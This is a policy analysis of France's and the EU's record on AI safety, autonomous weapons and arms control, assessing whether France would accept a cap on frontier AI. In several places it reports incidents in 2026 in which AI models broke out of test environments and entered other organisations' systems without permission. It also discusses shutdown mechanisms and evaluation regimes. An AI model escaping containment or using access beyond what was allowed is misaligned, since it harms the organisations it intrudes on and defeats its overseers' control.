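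The EU can sometimes join a treaty before all its member states have ratified it. In 2023 it joined the Istanbul Convention on violence against women, for the parts within its own powers, although six member states had not ratified it. The EU can also split an agreement in two. After the Court of Justice found in 2017 that the EU could not conclude its trade agreement with Singapore alone, the EU moved the disputed investment rules into a separate text. The trade part took effect in 2019, but some member states had still not ratified the investment part in 2025. A restraint agreement could similarly have a civil treaty for the EU and a military protocol for its members. But ratifying the protocol could take just as long, so other countries might refuse to carry out the civil treaty until the main European military powers had ratified both.

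A core group of willing states could act fastest. France could lead it, and Britain could join. But if the EU's power over civil training is exclusive, the group could not sign binding limits on such training without the EU's permission. The single market would also let companies avoid the limits by moving within the EU. Suppose France and the Netherlands adopted a strict cap and Sweden, which is on neither of the 2026 lists, did not. Mistral could move its next large training run to the data centre it plans in Sweden and then sell the model in Paris. France could hardly keep out a model that met the AI Act's requirements, because the Act is meant to give such models access to the whole EU market. A core group would therefore need an EU law to prevent companies from moving, and that would again require a qualified majority.

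European leaders have just combined these formats in their negotiating team for the Ukraine peace talks, which consists of the European Council, the Commission, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Poland. Costa wants it to speak with "one clear and united voice", Xinhua reported. A similar team could negotiate both parts of an AI agreement together, although the EU and each state would still have to ratify their own commitments. Its members would probably have to be different, because Italy and Poland signed neither of the 2026 declarations, while the Netherlands signed both and decides whether ASML may export its most advanced machines.

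## What France and the EU have said and signed

France and the EU have signed several texts on AI safety, but none caps a model's capability or training compute. A negotiator therefore needs to know how close these texts come to such a limit, and whether the later ones come closer.

One way to compare these texts is by what each would make a developer do. A text limits capability if some developer would have to stop a model or make it smaller. It requires testing if developers would have to examine their models and show the results to someone else. If nobody would have to do anything differently, it only states aims. The AI Act, for example, requires testing of the largest models but does not limit their capability. The verbs also matter, because governments that "commit" to something promise more than governments that "recognise" or "explore" it.

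### The AI Act talks of 2023

In September 2023, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the European Parliament that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, repeating a statement by leading AI scientists and executives. Two months later, Germany, France and Italy, the EU's three largest economies, tried to keep binding rules for the most powerful models out of the AI Act.

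The Commission had drafted the Act in 2021, before ChatGPT, and built it around uses of AI such as hiring and medical diagnosis. In June 2023 the Parliament added duties for developers of general models. By October the negotiators were close to a compromise with extra duties for the most powerful ones. On 10 November, France, Germany and Italy rejected that approach, and the talks on general models broke down.

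The three governments set out their alternative in a joint paper later that month. The Act would regulate applications of AI and leave the underlying models to codes of conduct, which would carry no penalties at first. Developers would publish model cards, which describe what a model can do, what its limits are and how its developer tested it.

They mainly argued that a general model has no single purpose, so its risks depend on what people do with it. They also worried that compliance would cost a young European company much more, relative to its size, than it would cost Google. Opponents answered that a small firm building on someone else's model cannot find or repair faults inside it, so the duties would fall on companies unable to meet them. Events have since strengthened the opponents' case. OpenAI was still testing its models when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so a law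 that covered only applications would not have applied.

Mistral was seven months old at the time of the joint paper and had released one small model, but it already had good access to the French government. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, advised the company, held shares in it and argued publicly against strict rules for general models. Arthur Mensch, its chief executive, wanted the Act to regulate products instead of models, which was close to what the three governments proposed. This doesn't prove that Mistral changed French policy. President Macron had his own reasons for wanting a French AI industry, and Germany had Aleph Alpha to protect.

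France and its partners lost on the main point, as the December 2023 deal included binding duties for general models and the 10^25 FLOP threshold. They did get a role for codes of practice and lighter duties for open-source models below the threshold. A few days later, Macron complained that Europe would regulate things it no longer produced or invented. In February 2024, all 27 governments, including France's, approved the text.

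The dispute is the best evidence of how France behaves when a binding rule might affect Mistral, because French officials were negotiating over a law rather than a declaration. They resisted even a duty to test. A training cap would require much more, although in 2023 no serious accident had yet given them a reason to want a cap. Mistral's models were also far below the threshold then, but Large 4 probably crosses it.

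### The Paris summit of February 2025

France hosted the third in a series of international AI summits on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. The first two had focused on safety. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU acknowledged that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Mistral, promised to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

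The Seoul commitment does limit capability, but each company sets its own limit and nobody can enforce it. The companies were supposed to publish their safety frameworks in time for the Paris summit. Mistral was not among the 12 companies that had done so by March 2025, according to a list by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models.

The Paris declaration had a much broader agenda. France, the EU, China, India and dozens of other signatories supported wider access to AI, open and trustworthy systems, good jobs, competition and lower energy use. It listed safety as one of several qualities AI should have. The declaration set no limits, required no testing and did little to follow up on the Seoul promises.

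The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in a speech at the summit. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. A refusal to sign is therefore weak evidence about how much safety a government wants.

Safety researchers criticised the summit for dropping the subject, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it a missed opportunity. The wider agenda brought no stronger commitments on jobs, energy or the concentration of power either. France could still argue that these were also serious problems and that a narrower agenda would have attracted fewer countries.

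The summit's firmest promises were about money. Macron announced €109 billion for AI in France, and von der Leyen announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion across the EU, including €20 billion for gigafactories. French Tech Journal's *AI Summit for Action Day 1* describes the French sum as private investment, so it shows more about Macron's priorities than about French public spending. The United Arab Emirates accounted for €30 to €50 billion of the French sum, or up to 46%, for a data centre in France, according to PYMNTS's *AI Summit*.

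Macron was open about those priorities. He declared the EU "back in the race", as The Irish Times' *Europe tries to close the large gap* (2025) reported, and asked Europe to cut red tape for AI projects. He also drew a comparison with Notre-Dame, the Paris cathedral that France reopened in December 2024, less than six years after a fire (DW, 2025). Fortune (2025) found that the talk on the sidelines was more sober because Europe was so far behind. GZERO Media's *France puts the AI in laissez faire* traced France's turn towards investment and lighter rules to late 2023, during the AI Act dispute.

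### Delaying the AI Act

Pressure to soften the Act continued after the summit. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, ASML and Airbus, asked the Commission to postpone the Act's main obligations by two years. The Commission refused. Mistral nevertheless signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models that month. Under the code's safety chapter, developers of the largest models set their own limits on acceptable risk in advance, as in Seoul, and hold back any model that exceeds them.

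By November 2025 Macron and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, wanted a delay too. The Commission then proposed to postpone the rules for high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The new deadline for AI built into products such as medical devices would be August 2028. The proposal left the main safety duties for the largest models in place, and the Commission's powers to enforce them took effect in August 2026, as scheduled.

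In 2023, France argued that the EU should regulate applications and leave models to voluntary codes. Three years later, the EU was doing almost the reverse, enforcing its rules for the largest models while trying to delay those for applications. The delays mostly helped companies that use AI, so not every call for simplification is opposition to control of frontier models. The 2025 letter from the companies is stronger evidence of opposition because it also asked for a pause on the duties for general models.

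### From Evian to the Security Council

France chaired the G7 in 2026 and hosted its leaders at Evian in June. The governments that signed the Paris Call in November listed the G7's AI meeting at Evian among the steps they were building on. French policy in June also had aims besides safety. On 17 June, Euronews' *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech* (2026) reported that the two countries had jointly called for Europe to control its own AI at a Paris technology fair.

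That summer, models from leading American companies broke out of their test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. France responded by calling a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September. It was the first time the Council had summoned the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Sam Altman of OpenAI attended in person, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, joined remotely.

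Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, gave his reasons in an October 2026 essay for the journal Le Grand Continent, *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle*. He wrote that the accidents had happened even though both companies had promised to secure their models better. He took the accidents as proof that models could act outside the limits their designers intended and had become a real threat. He added that it would be naive to assume governments knew about every incident. Barrot called the meeting the first stage of an international regulatory effort that would take time but was "irreversible".

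His argument leads most directly to compulsory incident reporting and outside supervision, the obvious remedies if companies break safety promises and governments learn of accidents only when someone tells them. Concluding that nobody should build more capable models until those checks work requires a further step. "Irreversible" describes the regulatory effort, not how strict the rules should be.

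France did give something up to call the meeting. The Council's presidency rotates monthly among its 15 members, and France held it in September, when world leaders gather in New York. It used the month to question American companies in public while the US president was dismissing the gravest risks of AI as a hoax. The meeting is better evidence of concern than another signature on a declaration. But any binding measure would need American and Chinese consent, so France could call the meeting without risking an obligation on Mistral.

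### The Call for Control

Two days before the Council met, Finland and Norway published the Call for Control, which von der Leyen and Merz signed. France was not among the first signatories. The text published by the President of Finland contains three requests. Companies should adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

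The leaders call for mandatory testing, but they address the request to companies and don't promise to pass laws. Testing before release would not have prevented the summer's accidents, because the models escaped while their developers were testing them.

The proposed institution comes closer to a restraint agreement than anything else that the Commission or Germany has signed. Its thresholds would depend on what a model can do, not on how much compute went into it. For example, states might agree to meet once evaluators found that a new model could carry out a cyberattack on a power grid without human help. But under the Call's wording, the developer could keep training until the meeting. If the meeting took three months to arrange, the frontier would gain another three or four points on the Epoch Capabilities Index at its usual pace.

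This would become a limit if one sentence were added requiring a developer whose model crosses a threshold to pause until the states have met. The leaders who signed in September might accept that more easily than a fixed cap, because it would have no effect until a model crossed a threshold. So far they have agreed only to explore the institution itself.

Macron has reportedly also called for an international body on AI. A negotiator should find out which powers he has in mind before relying on this, because a body that could halt a training run would conflict with some of France's present plans, while one that only compared test results would not.

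### What the Paris Call commits its signatories to

On 9 November 2026 Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, in Paris and by video, to agree the Paris Call for AI safety and security. The Government of the Netherlands lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories. The countries are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia.

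Press lists of the signatories differ, so the official Dutch list is safer to use. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies, including Japan's Sakana AI. Stanciuc reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Britain signed, although it had refused to sign the 2025 Paris declaration, partly because it considered the text too vague on security.

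The signatories made three groups of commitments. Under the first, they will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It is to cover cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that escape human control. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format so outsiders can compare models.

The second group concerns responsibility. Signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This commitment applies throughout a model's life and includes independent evaluation. Governments acknowledge that their laws should settle who is liable for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage. Developers will disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to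 the risk", which leaves them considerable discretion.

Developers also commit to mechanisms that can shut down model operations, "including during training and internal use". This commitment goes further than the Call for Control's request for testing before release, and it covers the stage when the summer's accidents happened. It would also be useful in a restraint agreement, since a government can't enforce a pause if the developer has no reliable way to stop.

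The promise has two gaps. The Paris Call does not specify when a developer must use the mechanism or who may order it to, so a company could install a working off switch and never use it. The promise also covers only operations within the developer's control. OpenAI can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but Mistral cannot recall copies of Large 4 that people have downloaded. The signatories acknowledge the danger that users can strip the safeguards out of an open-weight model, but they make no specific promise about it and also want to preserve the benefits of open release, so France gave up nothing here that Mistral needs.

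The third group covers information, and in it the signatories commit to sharing information on serious incidents and to early-warning systems. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. On a standing arrangement between countries, the signatories only see value in exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", which is vaguer than the institution in the Call for Control.

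CeSIA, the French Centre for AI Safety, objected that the Paris Call is weak because it sets no common limits on risk. Two companies could find that their models have the same ability to help make a biological weapon, draw opposite conclusions about whether to continue, and both still comply with the Call. CeSIA had helped organise a 2025 appeal for governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026.

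The objection is correct about the text, though governments may need some of these steps before they can agree on a limit. Countries that measure capability differently cannot enforce a common threshold, and the evaluation framework could give them a shared method. Limits on the signatories alone would also have left Google, Meta and the Chinese laboratories free to continue. The Paris Call's main weakness is that it contains no date or procedure for moving from shared tests to limits.

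The day after the meeting, Euronews' *Macron wants AI banned wherever it threatens children* (2026) reported that France was preparing a charter to protect its citizens from AI. Banning AI where it threatens children limits how companies may use a model but leaves them free to train a more capable one. Macron clearly doesn't object to bans in general, so a dislike of strict rules is a less likely explanation for the lack of any ceiling on capability in the Paris Call.

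### Three weeks later

On 2 December Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, chaired the Tech Creators summit at the presidential palace, according to Élysée's *Sommet des Tech Creators* (2026). Both had signed the safety declaration in November. The summit produced a second appeal with a very similar name, Élysée's *Paris call for European technological and industrial leadership and competitiveness* (2026). Anyone who cites "the Paris Call" in an offer should say which one they mean.

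The summit brought together 16 countries and 80 companies, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) in *马克龙：欧洲必须参与AI竞争，不能只做中美技术消费者* (2026). Mistral and ASML plan to build computing infrastructure together. Mistral will also develop models for designing cars and aircraft with BMW, Siemens and Airbus. Another 30 projects are worth more than €3 billion in total. The French presidency estimated that the eight largest projects could raise Europe's GDP by up to €150 billion a year between 2030 and 2035, but did not explain the figure.

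Macron spoke at another AI conference in Paris the next day. He argued that Europe had to join the AI race if it did not want to be a mere consumer of American or Chinese technology. Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026) reported that he called for more public and private money. In *Europa reivindica su papel en la inteligencia artificial*, González (2026) described political and business leaders in Paris who were convinced that Europe could win.

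Some of what they announced could go ahead under a restraint agreement. Macron strongly emphasized how quickly companies adopt AI, and companies could adopt existing models under any of the three kinds of agreement. A small enough model for designing aircraft parts might also fit under a strict cap.

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research laboratory that the leaders launched at the summit, would be harder to reconcile with a cap. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland started it with the Commission. According to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), it will start with more than €1 billion, of which private partners have promised €800 million over five years. The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million GPU hours a year.

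That is equivalent to about 11,400 GPUs running all year. If they are H100s, each capable of roughly 10^15 operations per second and running at 35% of that speed, the yearly total is:

10^8 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 × 0.35 ≈ 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP

This is six to thirteen times the compute that Mistral used for Large 4, and the laboratory would pass MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about three days. EFAI will probably divide the time among many experiments, and it intends to explore more than large language models, so it may never attempt a run of that size. But its founders say it is needed for research that requires more computing power than universities can provide, and a strict cap would severely restrict that research.

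The founders include Finland, which launched the Call for Control with Norway, and two of its signatories, Germany and the Commission. Other European governments besides France therefore want both stronger control of frontier models and more capable European ones.

### A turn towards restraint, or a licence to build?

| Text | French or EU role | Limits capability? | Requires testing? | Binding? |
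|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint paper, 2023 | France, with Germany and Italy | No | No, relies on codes of conduct | No |
| AI Act, 2024 | EU law | No | Yes, for the largest models | Yes |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | Mistral signed | Yes, but each company sets its own limit | Yes | No |
| Paris summit declaration, 2025 | France and the EU signed | No | No | No |
| Call for Control, 2026 | Commission and Germany on the first list | No, but proposes meetings at thresholds | Asks companies for it | No |
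| Paris Call on safety, 2026 | France signed | No, but promises shutdown mechanisms | Yes, with exceptions | No |

One reading of this record is that France has turned towards restraint. In 2023 it opposed even binding duties to test general models. By the end of 2026 it had taken the danger to the Security Council and signed a text on loss of control, independent evaluation and shutdown during training. The change followed serious accidents, as one would expect if the government had really been persuaded. The Paris Call is also much more specific than the declaration France sponsored 21 months earlier.

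The other reading is that France wants safety rules so that the public and businesses will accept faster building. The Paris Call describes its ambition as laying "the necessary foundations for safe adoption", and it supports independent evaluation partly because this would build trust and "enable wider adoption of AI". It never suggests that development should slow down. On this reading, Macron's December speeches are consistent with the November declaration, because France would first make AI trustworthy and then sell more of it.

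Commercial interest may also have helped. Testing, reporting and liability rules fall most heavily on the companies with the most capable models, and those companies are American. Mistral has already had to prepare for similar duties under the AI Act, so France can support them internationally with little extra burden. Barrot's alarm can still be sincere, since the accidents were real and one victim, Hugging Face, has French founders.

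The second reading explains more of the record. France's demands have grown stricter on testing and transparency, which affect Mistral little, but have not changed on capability, where the company could lose a great deal. The Security Council meeting is the best evidence for the first reading, but even there France's published argument was for regulation, not a halt. Negotiators can expect France to support evaluation, incident reporting and working off-switches, and to resist a ceiling that binds Mistral unless something changes France's calculation. The EU's position is similar, though the Commission and Germany have at least endorsed exploring an institution with capability thresholds.

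Asking France to support one narrow rule would help show which of the two readings is right. The rule would require any developer, including Mistral, to use its shutdown mechanism when a model fails an agreed test. Mistral has already promised to build the mechanism, so a government that wanted restraint would have little reason to refuse. If France wanted the rule to apply only to models more capable than Mistral's, the second reading would be much more likely.

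Whoever makes that request may soon be dealing with a different president, because France votes in the spring of 2027 and Macron cannot stand for a third consecutive term. His successor could drop the Paris Call without legal consequences, but would find it harder to abandon EFAI because it involves private partners and promised computing time.

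## What the autonomous weapons talks show

France's record on frontier AI covers only three years and one president. France has been negotiating about lethal autonomous weapons since 2013, under two presidents, so those talks are a better guide to how it might act after Macron leaves office. These weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. One example is a drone that searches an area for tanks and destroys any it finds without a person approving each strike.

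The main forum for talks on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, including every EU member state. It has five protocols, each with rules for one kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers. Løvold (2026) notes in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that a protocol on autonomous weapons would be the sixth. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty on these weapons. The parties to the CCW decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

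France helped start the talks. In 2013 the parties asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The chair, a French ambassador, led the first meeting in 2014. A formal Group of Governmental Experts took over in 2017.

### France's line since 2017

When the group first met, in November 2017, about twenty countries already wanted a ban. France and Germany instead proposed a political declaration affirming that humans should make the ultimate decisions about lethal force, to be followed by a code of conduct. Neither would have been legally binding.

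In April 2019 Florence Parly, then the French defence minister, said France refused to leave decisions of life and death to a machine that acted fully autonomously and escaped all human control. She promised that "Terminator" would not march in the 14 July parade. In the same speech she set out plans to expand military AI.

Two years later the ethics committee that advises the defence ministry defined the distinction Parly had drawn. It rejected fully autonomous weapons, which could change their own rules of engagement and attack without a commander's assessment of the situation. It accepted partly autonomous weapons under certain conditions. For example, a warship's defence system that shoots down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react would be acceptable, as long as a commander had switched it on and set its limits. The committee also wanted research on autonomy to continue,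 partly so that France could defend itself against enemies with fewer scruples.

France then took this distinction to Geneva as the "two-tier approach", which it promoted with Germany and other European states from 2021. The first tier bans weapons that nobody could use lawfully under international humanitarian law, the law that protects civilians in war. The second regulates the rest. Many governments support this structure, but it leaves open how many weapons belong in the first tier. The International Committee of the Red Cross would also ban autonomous weapons that target people. France's *Working Paper* (2024) for that year's CCW meeting proposes a much narrower ban, covering only systems that act "without any form of human subordination". For all others, France wanted "national measures to support their development and use". This ban would require France to give up almost nothing, because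 few generals would want a weapon that does not obey human commands.

France went further in September 2025, when it and 41 other countries told the expert group that the group's draft was ready for negotiation. Brazil delivered their *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025). The draft would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the design and use of others, so France was now willing to negotiate international rules for weapons that it had wanted to leave to national measures a year earlier. However, the countries asked for "an instrument", which need not be a binding treaty.

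Britain, Europe's other nuclear power, did not sign the statement, although it also prefers to hold these talks in the CCW. *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* (Moyes, 2025) counts 14 NATO members among the signatories. Some signatories have declared a military interest in autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, so a country can evidently want these weapons and still support rules on them.

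### Austria, Germany, the Netherlands and the European Parliament

Austria has wanted a treaty for much longer. Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiations on a binding instrument in 2018, while France was still promoting its declaration. Austria also led the General Assembly resolutions on the subject and hosted a large conference in Vienna in 2024. Its ambassador Gregor Schusterschitz called for binding rules by 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #73 The Need for Regulating Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

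The European Parliament agreed with Austria and voted 566 to 47 in September 2018 for negotiations on a binding ban, but it has no power over how member states vote in Geneva. A rule on EU spending had more effect. Since 2021, the European Defence Fund has been barred from funding lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control over strikes on people. France accepted this rule, which does not apply to national defence budgets.

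The parties that formed Germany's government in 2018 promised to seek a worldwide ban on weapons outside human control, but in Geneva Germany kept working with France on the weaker approach. German coalition agreements are therefore a poor guide to what Germany will propose in a negotiation.

The Netherlands rejected a moratorium in the 2010s and later supported the two-tier approach. As chair of the expert group from 2024 to 2026, it wrote successive versions of the draft. It is not listed among the 44 states that endorsed the written version of Brazil's statement in November 2025, probably because a chair has to appear neutral.

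That list (Varella 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*) includes 15 EU members. Of the five that border Russia, only Finland is on it. The other four, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, have the most reason to fear a Russian attack and may want to keep every military option open. Yet Estonia and Latvia signed the Call for Control of frontier models in September 2026, so reluctance to restrict weapons does not always extend to AI in general.

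### The General Assembly votes

UN General Assembly resolutions are not binding, and no country can veto them. The first on autonomous weapons, in 2023, asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The second arranged consultations in New York, and the third urged the expert group to finish its draft with a view to negotiations. In October 2026 the fourth called on the CCW to start negotiating. The table gives the votes in the First Committee, where all UN members vote on disarmament texts before the Assembly's final vote.

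| Year | For | Against | Abstained | France | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For | For |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For | For |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | For | Against |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Not among the opponents | Against |

*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) is the source of the 2026 figures and lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. Most EU members voted with France from 2023 to 2025. Poland appears to have abstained in 2024 and 2025, and the Baltic states and Romania appear to have abstained in 2024, but individual votes should be checked against the official record before they are cited.

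The first two French votes are weak evidence, since the United States voted the same way while opposing a treaty. The 2025 vote is better evidence because France voted differently from the United States. But France risked little, since the resolution did not restrict any weapon.

### How the 2026 talks ended

The expert group met twice in 2026. In March the United States rejected the term "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care" instead (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). France had called human control one of the foundations of the whole approach in its 2024 paper, so it was with the majority on this point. France was also one of the more active delegations, with at least five statements that week (Automated Decision Research, 2026, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*). By September, 76 states wanted negotiations on the basis of the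 draft, including 70 of the 128 CCW parties.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, its Dutch chair later told a preparatory meeting (United Nations, 2026). Burkhalter's *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?* reports that the governments agreed on a definition of the weapons and some basic principles. Consensus required major concessions, and Løvold reports that American and Russian diplomats deleted or weakened provisions that had wide support.

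Austria, Belgium, Ireland and four countries from outside Europe then proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol by the end of that year. France was not among the seven. A Peruvian diplomat suggested a slower timetable, with a draft by 2028, for the CCW's Review Conference in November.

A dispute over observers' speaking rights delayed the conference's discussion of autonomous weapons. The EU has attended CCW meetings as an observer since 1995 and often uses its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day, and to be stopped altogether if any party objected to their remarks. The EU would face the same problem if it joined AI talks as an observer in a forum that decides by consensus.

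A clear majority supported the Peruvian proposal early in the week. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how its wording changed through the last night. The proposed protocol became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. By 3:30 on Saturday morning, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed, after Russia refused to accept either.

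The experts now have until the end of 2028 to draft a text, and governments will decide only then whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told the Associated Press that technology was moving faster than diplomacy (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Governments would have to reach an agreement on frontier AI more quickly than this.

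### A claim about what France accepts

The French record suggests that France accepts bans on weapons it does not intend to build and regulation of those it does. French support for banning a weapon that its forces had or were planning to buy would count against this claim, as would a refusal to regulate such a weapon at all.

The autonomous weapons talks fit the first half well. France would keep the systems its forces are developing and ban those without any human subordination, which Parly had already said France would not use. This does not prove that France's plans determined its principles, since French officers may dislike weapons they cannot control, which would explain both the plans and the diplomacy. The difference matters to a negotiator because a government that fears losing control might change its plans when it sees new evidence of danger.

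The second half fits less well. In 2024 France wanted only national measures for the weapons it might build, and in the 2023 AI Act talks it resisted binding rules for the models that Mistral was building. It was more willing to accept rules that its own authorities would apply, and the Paris Call's reliance on national standards is consistent with that preference. France's support for the 2025 draft is the main evidence that it can go further, but France risked fairly little by supporting it, given the American and Russian vetoes.

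### Weapons that France gave up

Older treaties are a harder test, because they required France to give up weapons it owned. France had produced anti-personnel landmines for decades and had more than a million of them when it signed the mine ban treaty in 1997. By the end of 1999 it had destroyed all but a few thousand, which it kept for training. It did this even though the United States, Russia and China stayed out of the treaty.

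Cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, are a second exception. France used them in the 1991 Gulf War, but it signed the 2008 treaty against them and destroyed about 35,000 munitions containing nearly 15 million small bombs. In a statement to the treaty's members, France said it had used its diplomats to persuade other countries to join, while large producers remained outside the treaty.

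But France gave up weapons that its army could spare and kept a better one for part of the same job. During the final negotiations it withdrew an old rocket that made up most of its stock. The treaty's definition of cluster munitions left out BONUS, a modern French-Swedish artillery shell that releases two guided munitions to search for armoured vehicles.

Chemical weapons are the most encouraging precedent for a universal cap. In the 1980s the French government planned to acquire a chemical arsenal as a deterrent, but later dropped the plan and hosted the signing of the Chemical Weapons Convention in Paris in 1993. France accepted the treaty, which bans the weapons for everyone, including the United States and Russia, and lets international inspectors into private chemical plants.

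A better version of the claim would therefore be that France accepts a ban on something it has or plans if it no longer needs it much, if the treaty leaves it a good substitute, or if its rivals give up the same thing under inspection. This version fits all three treaties, but a rule with three exceptions is easy to fit to a few past cases, so it deserves confidence only if it also predicts new ones.

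One may come soon, because the head of the Norwegian Red Cross has urged Norway and others to prepare a "parallel process" outside the CCW, like the one that produced the mine ban, Løvold reports. In its 2024 paper, France argued that only the CCW could produce rules that the states likely to build these weapons would accept. Under the revised claim, if talks begin elsewhere, France will join only if the draft exempts its partly autonomous weapons. The claim would be refuted if France signed a treaty that stopped one of its major programmes and that neither the United States nor Russia had joined.

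Applied to frontier models, the claim implies that France's response would depend on the limit proposed. France would refuse a strict cap under a tiered regime, because American companies would not have to follow it, unless France came to see guaranteed access as a good substitute. A strict universal cap would have a better chance because the chemical precedent would apply. A cap at today's frontier would be easiest for France to accept, at least until Mistral came close to it.

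### Where the comparison fails

Governments define autonomous weapons largely by how people use them. A drone that can find and strike a tank is not fully autonomous if an operator must approve the strike, but a software change could remove that step. France could therefore ban full autonomy without giving up such a drone. A compute cap applies regardless of use, so a training run of 10^25 FLOP exceeds MIRI's limit whether the developer wants to diagnose cancer or plan air strikes.

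France could still propose an AI ban that resembles its ban on fully autonomous weapons. It might offer to outlaw models that operate outside human control, which no one, including Mistral, says they want to build. Such a ban would sound strict but might change very little, because developers can lose control of a model without intending to, as OpenAI did when its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A useful rule has to apply before control fails, as a mandatory shutdown after a failed test would. Negotiators should ask which planned European models each French definition would stop.

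Rules on autonomous weapons are also harder to verify than limits on large training runs. Inspectors who examined a captured drone might find that it could attack on its own, but to tell whether an operator had approved its last strike, they would need records that the army itself controlled. With a large training run, inspectors can count chips and measure computing time. France's willingness to discuss rules for autonomous weapons is therefore weak evidence that it would let foreign inspectors into Bruyères-le-Châtel. It might well resist a compute limit more, because others could more easily catch it breaking the rules.

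Frontier AI restraint would also need agreement from fewer countries. Many states can build armed drones, and the CCW gave each of its 128 parties a veto. Far fewer can build frontier models, so negotiators could start in a smaller forum without Russia, whose diplomats resisted longest in Geneva. They would still need the United States, which also opposed binding rules there.

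## France's nuclear status and unequal agreements

France joined the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and chemical weapons on the same terms as the other parties. The NPT, by contrast, gives it a privileged status that it probably would not have under a tiered AI regime. Its nuclear history shows how it has used that status and how it responded when Washington offered it a lesser one.

### American offers that France refused

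French leaders had decided to acquire the bomb by 1954, four years before Charles de Gaulle returned to power, so the programme never depended on his ideas alone. The first test followed in February 1960. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *French Nuclear Program* (2017), the United States kept its nuclear secrets even from allies, so France developed the weapon independently, and the bomb became part of its national identity. In *The Radiance of France* (1998), the historian Gabrielle Hecht describes how engineers and officials presented nuclear technology as a way to restore French greatness after the Second World War and the loss of the colonies.

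De Gaulle wanted France to have its own nuclear weapons and a say over the West's. In 1958 he proposed that France, the United States and Britain have equal standing within NATO on nuclear strategy. The proposal failed. Blakemore, writing for the History Channel, says this failure led to France's gradual withdrawal from NATO's military structures, which ended in a final break in 1966.

In December 1962, President John F. Kennedy agreed to sell Britain Polaris missiles for its submarines and offered France similar terms. The offer resembles guaranteed access to frontier AI models. Britain accepted and still relies on American missiles. De Gaulle publicly refused on 14 January 1963, partly because France had neither the submarines nor warheads small enough for Polaris, and partly because he objected to placing French weapons in a joint NATO force.

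Washington then tried to slow the French programme. In April 1964, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* ordered controls on exports that might significantly affect the timing, quality or cost of French strategic weapons. The controls covered large computers, which weapons designers needed. Partly in response, France launched the Plan Calcul, a state programme to build a national computer industry, in 1966.

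Ten years later, in the mid-1970s, French weapons designers still wanted American computers and ordered a Control Data 7600, one of the fastest of its time. According to a memorandum published by the US State Department, IBM protested because American officials had consistently told it that such sales were forbidden. Kissinger wrote in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford* that France attached "very great practical and symbolic significance" to the computer. France had built its bomb despite American export controls, but the Plan Calcul had not ended its dependence on American computers.

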